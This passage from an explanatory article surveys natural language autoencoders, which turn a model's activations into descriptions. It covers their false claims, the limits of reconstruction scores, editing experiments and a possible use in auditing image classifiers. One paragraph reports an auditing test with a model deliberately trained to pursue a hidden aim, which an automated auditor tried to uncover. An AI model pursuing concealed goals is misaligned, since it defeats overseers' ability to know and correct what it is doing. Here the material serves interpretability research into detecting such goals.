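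A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 30% of the activation can't be put into words, because the score was still rising slowly with more training and the second copy may fail to recover information that the text conveys. The score could also be too high if the two copies used words as a private code, much as a concept bottleneck can pass unnamed information through its concept scores. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information seems to depend on what the words mean.

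The descriptions still contain many false statements. For example, the autoencoder's description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more often correct than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several points in the text. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

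Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction is the wrong test because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still give a false account of what the activation does. Similarly, "the house opposite the bakery" is enough for a postman to find a house but doesn't describe its occupants or interior. The objection applies to audits because an audit has to determine how a feature affects the predictions.

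*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also warns about taking a reconstruction score as a measure of truth. It uses cosine similarity and first measures the average similarity between reconstructions and activations that don't belong together. It then rescales the result:

adjusted score = (similarity − chance similarity) / (1 − chance similarity)

If unrelated pairs already have a similarity of 0.8, a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.9 has an adjusted score of only 0.5. The paper checks the truth of individual claims separately, because even a high adjusted score is weak evidence that any particular claim is true.

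### Testing the translations

The best evidence that the descriptions capture something real comes from editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, was completing a couplet, the description of its activation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the references to rabbits with references to mice, turned the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as intended in about half of the attempts, though some of the new lines were odd.

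In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian even before the user had mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the mention of vodka did not explain the switch. They suspected faulty training data and found examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The procedure for an image shortcut is similar, in that a description suggests a cause, an intervention rules out an alternative, and the training data provides the explanation.

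The autoencoders have also helped in a more formal test. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, and an automated auditor had to discover that aim without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the auditor succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the autoencoders' descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the method can reveal information that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to identify a blogger's age group from blog posts, the period of an old book from excerpts, and the native language of non-native English speakers from their essays. The model was almost always more accurate when it received descriptions of its own activations than when it received the text itself.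 A vision-language model that encodes compression but can't name it has a similar problem, so this is perhaps the most promising result for image audits.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring reliance. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside one of the wrong answers. If the model answered incorrectly, they removed the mark to see whether the answer changed, then tested whether the descriptions could be used to tell that the mark had caused the error. Performance improved early in training but not afterwards, and changes to the autoencoder that helped on other tests didn't help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would have answered a different question.

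If they are right, even a perfect translation might reveal that a classifier represents compression without showing that its answer depends on compression. To test that, an engineer would still have to resave the picture with different compression and see whether the answer changes.

Training for longer can also make the descriptions less useful. They eventually became worse for identifying a book's period and for revealing the reasoning behind answers to maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding true ones during a short final stage of training. When they used this reward throughout, the descriptions became vague, which makes false claims easier to avoid.

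*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) avoids some of these problems by generating examples instead of explanations. The method takes a direction in a language model's activations and writes texts that should activate it strongly, which anyone can check by running the model on them. It succeeded for 89% of a set of features that it had not trained on. Unlike an explanation, an example can't be a false description of the model, but a person still has to work out what the examples have in common.

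Because the descriptions can be wrong, Anthropic tries to confirm them by independent methods before fully trusting them. Producing a long description for every activation is also too expensive for large-scale monitoring while a model is training. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has shifted its focus from explaining networks completely to safety work that is likely to matter within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to improve and test tools that inspect activations directly.

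### What an image version would have to overcome

These experiments with autoencoders and new words concern language models, whereas researchers have tested compression, resizing and frequency cues directly in image classifiers. Researchers have also used StylEx on image classifiers, but mainly to look for visible attributes.

An autoencoder for an image classifier would probably inherit some of the weaknesses of captions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started their training with written summaries, and the nearest equivalent for pictures would be captions, which seldom mention compression. Rewarding accurate reconstruction could lead the autoencoder to add what the captions omit, but only if doing so improved the score enough. Suppose compression accounts for 1% of the variance in the classifier's activations. A description that omits it could still score 0.99, even if compression determined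 the classifier's answer for most of the clean cats.

Combining translation with intervention might work better. An engineer could save each cat picture at two quality settings, subtract the classifier's activation on one copy from its activation on the other, and average the differences over many cats. Most of what the pictures show would cancel out, leaving mainly the classifier's response to compression. A version of Feng's method adapted to images could then generate pictures that produce the same response. The engineer could run the classifier on those pictures and ask people what they see in them, perhaps after increasing the contrast.
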